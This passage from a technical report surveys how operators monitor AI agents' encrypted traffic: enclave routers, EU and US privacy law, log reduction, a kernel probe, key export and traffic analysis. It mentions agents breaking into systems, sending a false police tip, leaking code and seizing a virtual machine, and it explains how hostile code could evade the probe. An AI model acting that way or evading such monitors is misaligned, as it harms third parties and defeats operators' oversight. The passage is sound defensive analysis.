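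The proposed router, AEGIS, puts the code that handles plaintext in an enclave, a part of the machine that even its administrator can't read or modify. The operator publishes the source code, and each client reviews it, rebuilds it and stores a fingerprint of the result. At the start of a session, the hardware signs a statement of which code the enclave is running, a step called attestation. A small program on the client's side compares the statement with the stored fingerprint and sends the request only if they match. The enclave then forwards the request body unchanged to one of a fixed set of provider addresses. Software outside the enclave chooses the account and does the billing, using token counts, status and timing but receiving no text.

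All four attacks worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The client still has to trust its review of the code, so the researchers kept the central part to 851 lines. They also planted ten faults in copies of the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The researchers think this suggests that such a review is feasible but does not prove that it would be complete.

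The design leaves several gaps:

- The router's operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Earlier research reconstructed text from a streamed reply using only this information, and a router's operator is well placed to do so because it can train a model on traffic from its own accounts.
- The researchers did not consider physical attacks or leaks through the processor's behaviour.
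- The enclave accepts any valid certificate for the provider's hostname, so a compromised CA could help an attacker impersonate the provider.
- The provider still receives the whole conversation.

AEGIS would also prevent legitimate monitoring, since it forwards request bodies without logging them. A monitor could run its detector inside the enclave and release only the verdicts, but each verdict would still reveal something about the text, and clients would have much more code to review. The closest comparable router does more of its work inside the enclave and has 10,434 lines of code, compared with 1,236 for AEGIS by the same count.

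### European law: necessity, notice and retention

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about identifiable people, whether a person or a program sent it. The most detailed recent guidance on decrypting web traffic at work is the *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) from CNIL, France's data protection authority. This non-binding recommendation covers proxies that filter employees' web access.

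An organisation needs a legal basis for processing personal data. CNIL says employers can rely on their legitimate interest in security if they weigh it against the interests of the people affected. They can't claim that the GDPR's general duty of security obliges them to install a TLS inspection proxy. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection until 2018, said consent is rarely an alternative because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely.

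The Working Party uses a TLS inspection appliance as one of its examples. It considers it disproportionate to monitor everything employees do online and tells employers to look for less intrusive methods first. If blocking a website would solve the problem, the employer should do that instead of monitoring all communications. By the same reasoning, an agent's operator would start with port-level rules and hostname lists, and decrypt traffic only where these can't separate permitted requests from forbidden ones, as on `code.example`.

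CNIL also recommends a formal impact assessment if the processing meets at least two of four criteria: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them, so a proxy that systematically logs their agents' requests could easily meet the last two.

Employers should inform each person individually, no later than when they join. The notice should explain which categories of site the proxy doesn't decrypt and that the proxy doesn't keep the content of requests. CNIL names employees and visitors as the people to inform, but it gives no procedure for informing the customers and correspondents whose details an agent might send.

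CNIL advises keeping logs for six months to a year and says an employer must justify keeping them longer. The proxy should not keep the content of decrypted requests, or passwords and identifiers in URLs, unless it detects malicious code.

This guidance doesn't cover the main reason for inspecting agents. CNIL excludes the analysis of outgoing traffic and data-loss prevention (tools that look for confidential data being sent out), and its summary of the public consultation confirms that exclusion (CNIL, 2026). The Article 29 Working Party does discuss a tool that scans employees' outgoing email. It says that users should know the rules the tool applies, and that the tool should warn the sender before a suspicious message leaves so that they can cancel it. With an agent, the tool would warn the agent's user, which is practical in an interactive session but not in an overnight run.

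Neither text mentions AI agents. The word "agents" does appear in CNIL's recommendation, but there it means staff. Regulators have only recently begun to publish guidance on the software kind:

- AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, is a 71-page introduction to the subject. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that logs help with audits but that excessive logging can itself become intrusive monitoring.
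- CNIL and France's AI council published a note on agents and personal data on 20 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties and Council for AI* (2026). Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco (2026), in *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council*, describe it as exploratory.

For the details of decryption, an operator still has to adapt rules that regulators wrote for employees' browsing.

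### US law: consent and contents

The federal interception statute, U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes intentionally intercepting an electronic communication a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Two exceptions matter most here. A private person or company may intercept a communication as a party to it or with one party's prior consent, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The staff of a communication service may also intercept traffic when necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's rights or property.

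A company that runs its own coding agent can argue that it is a party to the agent's requests. A company that rents out sandboxes has a weaker argument, so it would do better to get its customers' consent in the contract. For a personal assistant, the user's consent appears to be enough under federal law to inspect the assistant's web sessions, even when they include email written by other people. Some states require everyone's consent.

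The statute doesn't address AI agents either. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* lists individuals, organisations and government staff under "person" but not software, so consent presumably has to come from the person or organisation that the agent works for. The definitions don't settle whose communication it is when an agent writes and sends a request that nobody has read.

Under this law, intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents, which include any information about its substance or meaning. The definition of contents also covered the identity of the parties until Congress removed those words in 1986. The search about chemotherapy therefore seems to count as contents, but a log of hostnames does not seem to. An operator who starts logging full URLs instead of only hostnames may need consent that was unnecessary before.

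European regulators give consent much less weight when it comes from employees. A company with staff in Europe and on another continent can't rely on one signed consent form for both groups.

### What each safeguard costs the monitor

A proxy can examine the full request in memory, decide whether to allow it, and write only a reduced entry to the log. For the search above, the two versions might look like this:

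```
Full entry
09:14:52 run=8841 GET https://search.example/results?q=dismissed+during+chemotherapy+can+i+claim
         cookie=session:9f3c71d0 status=200

Reduced entry
09:14:52 run=8841 GET https://search.example/results
         query_bytes=43 cookie_id=5d1e status=200
```

The reduced entry still shows the query's length, so a query of several thousand bytes would stand out. The `cookie_id` is a fingerprint that the proxy computes from the cookie with a secret key. It lets an investigator see that two requests used the same login, but nobody can log in with it.

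Examining everything and recording little fits the European guidance well. But if the detector misses a leak, the log doesn't contain the leaked content. For example, if the proxy allows the post to the stranger's repository (c), the reduced log doesn't show which code the agent sent.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log only the host and path | Search terms, tokens and documents | Evidence of data in queries, headers and bodies; the difference between MCP calls to the same URL |
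| Remove tokens and query strings | Logins and search terms | The secret or search itself; the account, if only the token identifies it and the proxy keeps no fingerprint |
| Don't decrypt sensitive sites | Everything except the hostname on those sites | The ability to log or block individual requests there |
| Delete logs early | Old data, if someone steals or misuses the log | Evidence about leaks that come to light late |
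| Restrict access to logs | Logged data, from curious or dishonest staff | Speed in an investigation |

Logging only the host and path suits the coding agent, because the path on `code.example` identifies the account. It protects privacy less on a site with paths such as `/patients/4711/results`, which include a patient number. The operator can replace the number with a placeholder, but has to write a rule for each site to do this.

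Exempting sensitive sites from decryption weakens monitoring of agents more than monitoring of staff. CNIL suggests leaving banks, health sites and public administrations undecrypted, and the Article 29 Working Party also mentions private webmail. An exemption for public administrations would have left Claude's false tip to a police department undecrypted, so a rule against `POST` could not have stopped it.

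For many agents, the operator can avoid this choice by blocking the connection. A coding agent, unlike an employee on a lunch break, has no reason to visit a bank, so blocking bank sites exposes nobody's data and leaves no traffic unread. A personal assistant that pays bills needs those sites, but its user could approve each payment in person so that the operator doesn't need to record the bank's pages.

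Deleting logs early is a problem because companies have been slow to notice their agents' misconduct. Anthropic learned of the police tip after 72 days and of Claude's fourth break-in after roughly six months or more. A log deleted after 30 days would have been useless in both cases. CNIL's retention range of six months to a year would have covered the first and probably the second. An operator could keep full entries for a few days, while staff can still act on an alert, and reduced entries for six months.

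Restricting access to the log keeps all the evidence in it. CNIL recommends admitting only authorised administrators, who sign a confidentiality clause and log in with more than one factor. A responder who gets an alert at night may have to wait for an authorised administrator. The wait matters less if the proxy blocks forbidden requests automatically, since nobody has to open the log first.

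## Alternatives: reading on the host and analysing encrypted traffic

Many of the drawbacks of interception arise because the proxy gives the client a certificate of its own making. This breaks programs that pin certificates, requires a CA in every trust store and makes the proxy responsible for verifying the real server. Three other methods leave the server's own certificate in place. An operator can read the data on the agent's machine before TLS encrypts it, collect the session keys and decrypt a recording of the traffic, or leave the traffic encrypted and make inferences from its size, timing and handshake.

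### Holding a connection in the kernel

*Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a prototype for agents that run in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The prototype uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One part checks where a connection goes, and another checks what the agent sends over it.

When a program in the sandbox tries to open a TCP connection, the eBPF program records the destination, the process and the kernel's identifier for the connection. It then redirects the connection to an interceptor on the same machine. The interceptor reads the first bytes, which usually contain the SNI or an unencrypted request, and requests a decision from a verifier in a separate container. It contacts the real destination only if the verifier returns a signed, single-use approval for that connection. If no approval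 arrives by the deadline, which was one second in the tests, the interceptor resets the connection.

A refused destination receives no packets, although its owner may still see the earlier DNS lookup. The check added a median of 4.3 milliseconds on a single machine and 18 milliseconds in a busier test on a small cluster.

The kernel applies the check to every process in the agent's containers, so a program can't avoid it by ignoring proxy settings. In Gopalakrishna's comparison, a direct connection bypassed an ordinary proxy but not Connection Escrow. That proxy was a weak baseline, because no firewall rule forced traffic through it.

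### Matching plaintext to encrypted records

To check content, Connection Escrow attaches a probe to the function that a program calls to send data over TLS. In OpenSSL, this is `SSL_write`, which receives the data before encryption. At each call, the kernel copies up to 16 kilobytes of the data for the interceptor. For the post to a stranger's repository (c), the copy would contain `POST /zed/notes/issues` if the client used HTTP/1.1.

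The TLS library then encrypts the data and sends it in one or more records of up to 16 kilobytes each. The interceptor has to work out which records belong to which write:

1. Further probes record which network connection each TLS session uses, so the interceptor can assign the copied text to the right connection.
2. The interceptor holds the encrypted record while a model scores the text.
3. If the model approves, the interceptor releases records until they account for the full length of the write. It knows how many bytes encryption adds because it measured this on the first record.
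4. The interceptor treats the next record as the start of a new write and waits for its text.

If the model refuses, the interceptor resets the connection, and the held record never leaves the machine.

The client performs its TLS handshake with the real server and checks the real certificate, while the interceptor only relays encrypted bytes. Certificate pinning therefore works, and mutual TLS should too, because the client signs its own handshake with the server. But the interceptor can't change what it relays, so the sandbox has to hold real credentials.

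The interceptor has no decryption key, but it still reads what the agent sends, so much of the privacy problem remains. It doesn't read responses, which keeps the emails and web pages the agent receives private but also prevents the operator from searching them for planted instructions.

If a record arrives without matching plaintext, the interceptor waits briefly and then resets the connection. A program whose TLS library the probe can't read therefore loses TLS access instead of escaping inspection. In TLS 1.3, the client's last handshake message looks from outside like ordinary data, but it doesn't match anything the program wrote. The interceptor has to let that message through but stop data whose plaintext it missed, and Gopalakrishna doesn't explain how it tells them apart. All the tests of the content check used TLS 1.2.

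Those tests used three simple agents, each with a different form of TLS library. Each agent sent a harmless `GET` request and then, over the same connection, a `POST` containing a string resembling a card number. An early version of the system checked only the first record and let the `POST` through every time. The full version blocked it every time, and the server received only the `GET`. It also handled two connections whose writes alternated, and a single write that spanned three records.

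These results support the matching method but provide little evidence about catching real leaks, because the model is a placeholder that looks for features such as card-like numbers and sensitive words, which the test request contained. The paper also gives no timing for the content check, which needs a model call for every write.

### Why the TLS library matters

A proxy reads the TLS protocol, which is the same whatever library the client uses. But a probe has to be attached to the library's write function and written for the way that function receives its data. Some programs load OpenSSL from a separate file, others have it built into their own executable, and Go programs normally use Go's own TLS code. Connection Escrow supports these three cases. Rustls, a TLS library for Rust programs, would need another probe. If a developer has removed the function names from an executable, the operator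 has to find the write function by other means.

Even when the probe detects a write, the model may also not get the information it needs. Decoding HTTP/2's compressed headers requires the earlier headers from the same connection. The prototype has no decoder, so it couldn't read the account name `zed` in an HTTP/2 request. It would also capture only about a third of the 48-kilobyte post if a client sent it in a single write.

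Hostile code could evade the probe by passing harmless text to the function the probe watches while sending the real data another way, or by changing the data after the probe has copied it. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends the content check for non-malicious software that receives hostile instructions, and relies on the connection check to control hostile code. That distinction is hard to maintain for coding agents, because a prompt injection can make an agent write and run hostile code.

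The probes must also run in the same kernel as the agent. Containers share their host's kernel, but a virtual machine has its own, so the operator would have to install the probes inside it. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine, as one of OpenAI's did in July, could remove them, so the operator would still need a firewall outside the machine.

### Exporting session keys

Many programs can write each TLS session's secrets to a file, a feature developers use for debugging. With `curl`, Firefox and Chrome, the operator sets the environment variable `SSLKEYLOGFILE` to the file's name. A recorder elsewhere on the network copies the encrypted packets, and an analysis program such as Wireshark uses the secrets to decrypt the copy.

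The client receives the server's original certificate because no proxy stands in for the server, so pinning and mutual TLS work normally and the client needs no extra CA. A thief who obtains one session's secrets can read that session, whereas one who steals a CA key can use it to help impersonate any website.

Key export is poorly suited to blocking because the recorder works on a copy of the traffic, and the original request may reach the server before the recorder has the keys to read it. A device could hold the packets until the keys arrived, but it would have to be in the traffic's path and delay every connection, much as a proxy does.

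The delay matters much less for investigations. The operator can store the recording and the keys separately, give different people access to each, and combine them only after an incident. If someone discovered the agent's post to `zed` a month later, an investigator could read the exact code it sent, which a reduced proxy log wouldn't show. Deleting the keys makes the recording unreadable, so the operator can enforce a retention limit without searching through the packets. Until the keys are deleted, anyone who obtains both them and the recording can read all the recorded traffic, including passwords and access tokens.

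The method works only if the client exports its keys. An agent with a shell can unset the variable, and a Go program exports keys only if its developer added that feature. The investigator can at least find the gaps by looking for recorded connections with no matching keys.

### Recognising a topic, an agent or a model

TLS leaves data lengths visible, and these are unusually informative in traffic from language models. A model often sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them, so packet sizes follow word lengths and the gaps between packets follow the model's speed. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites three studies from 2025 and 2026 that exploit such patterns. The studies cover traffic to and from AI services, not an agent's requests to other websites.

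In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering from the encrypted replies. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of the question many times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% if a classifier ranks every target conversation above all the others. The paper's text reports scores above 98% for 17 models, but its table shows only 12 above that level and one at exactly 98.0%. The lowest score was 71.2%.

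Conversations about one sensitive topic are rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated precision for one target among 10,000 other conversations. For 17 models, the estimate was 100% when the classifier caught between 5% and 20% of the targets. These estimates are fragile because, as other figures in the same table suggest, each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them would have reduced the estimated precision at 20% recall from 100% to less than 5%. The researchers advise interpreting the estimates conservatively.

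Providers can also change the pattern, as OpenAI and Microsoft did by adding random padding to their replies after the researchers reported the problem. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, padding reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers thought this was probably enough to remove the practical risk from current techniques.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identified which agent a person was using from traffic patterns. For example, an agent that creates an image first sends some text, then pauses, then produces a large burst of data. Their classifier picked the right agent out of 50 in 86.7% of cases and the right type of activity out of five in 94.1%. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder to classify. In tests that included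 agents missing from the training data, the median F1 score exceeded 0.80.

They also guessed each person's occupation from the agents that person used. The correct category, out of 12, was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful. Random guessing would give 25%. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%.

The most recent of the three studies comes from Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. The main experiments in the paper give lower accuracies than its abstract:

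| What the classifier identified | Abstract | Main experiments | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, out of 10 | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| The kind of prompt, out of 6 | 76.7% | 67.4% | 17% |
| The task of a group of agents, out of 10 | up to 90.7% | 85–86% | 10% |

Pouryousef and colleagues ran fairly small open models on their own server and captured the traffic there, although the paper's title refers to cloud services, so the results leave out the delays and competing traffic of a commercial service. Rewording the prompts reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. A classifier trained on groups of agents that coordinated in one way recognised 83% of tasks in similar groups, but only 52% in groups that coordinated differently.

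TLS fingerprinting uses the handshake, as the method for detecting interception did. JA3 and its successor JA4 condense the ClientHello into a short code. A monitor can use the code to distinguish `curl` from Chrome before the client sends a request. But many programs share a TLS library and so can have the same fingerprint, and a program can copy Chrome's ClientHello.

### Why this doesn't recover the URL

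These classifiers can only output labels from a list learned in training. A URL can contain almost any text, and an attacker can create a new account at any time, so no training set could cover every URL and account. Public web pages are a partial exception, because an observer can load a known set of pages in advance and learn the pattern of packets each one produces.

That doesn't help distinguish the push to the owner's repository (b) from the post to a stranger's (c). Both send data to `code.example`, and either could be any size. The path `/zed/notes` is three characters shorter than `/acme/billing`, but nobody could isolate that difference in a 48-kilobyte upload of unknown content. At best, the observer would notice that the upload was unusually large.

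An observer also learns less about who is responsible. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that traffic analysis gives a probability, not the name of a process or user. ShieldNet raised many false alarms without decryption, which is a reason not to treat such a probability as proof.

### Five points of comparison

| | Intercepting proxy | Probe on the host | Session-key export | Encrypted traffic analysis |
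|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Full requests and responses | Outgoing data, with the prototype's limits | Full requests and responses, if the keys are available | Probable topic, agent, model or client software |
| Can it block a request? | Yes | Yes | Not in the usual setup | Only from the handshake, since the other patterns appear too late |
| Does pinning stop it? | Yes | No | No | No |
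| Who else can read the plaintext? | The proxy's operator | The host's operator | Anyone with both the recording and the keys | Nobody |
| What it needs on the agent's machine | A CA in every trust store | Kernel access and a probe for each library | Programs that export their keys | Nothing |

An operator who controls the sandbox should usually start with an intercepting proxy. It reads both directions whatever TLS library the program uses, and it can keep real credentials out of the sandbox. A host probe is most useful for pinned programs on the bypass list, where the proxy sees only a hostname. Connection Escrow is still one independent researcher's prototype, so an operator could try it for those programs but shouldn't rely on it alone. Key export suits test runs where the operator mainly wants a complete record and the firewall already limits where the agent can connect.

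A company that manages its employees' laptops but doesn't run their agents in sandboxes can use a sensor on each laptop. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes one for Windows that reports which process is connected to a known AI service without reading any content. On one test machine, it detected every simulated agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three.

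An organisation that controls only the network, such as a university whose students bring their own laptops, can't install a CA, a probe or a sensor on the devices. It can block addresses and readable hostnames, and use traffic analysis to decide what to investigate. To find out which repository received a suspicious upload, it would have to ask the laptop's owner or the hosting site.
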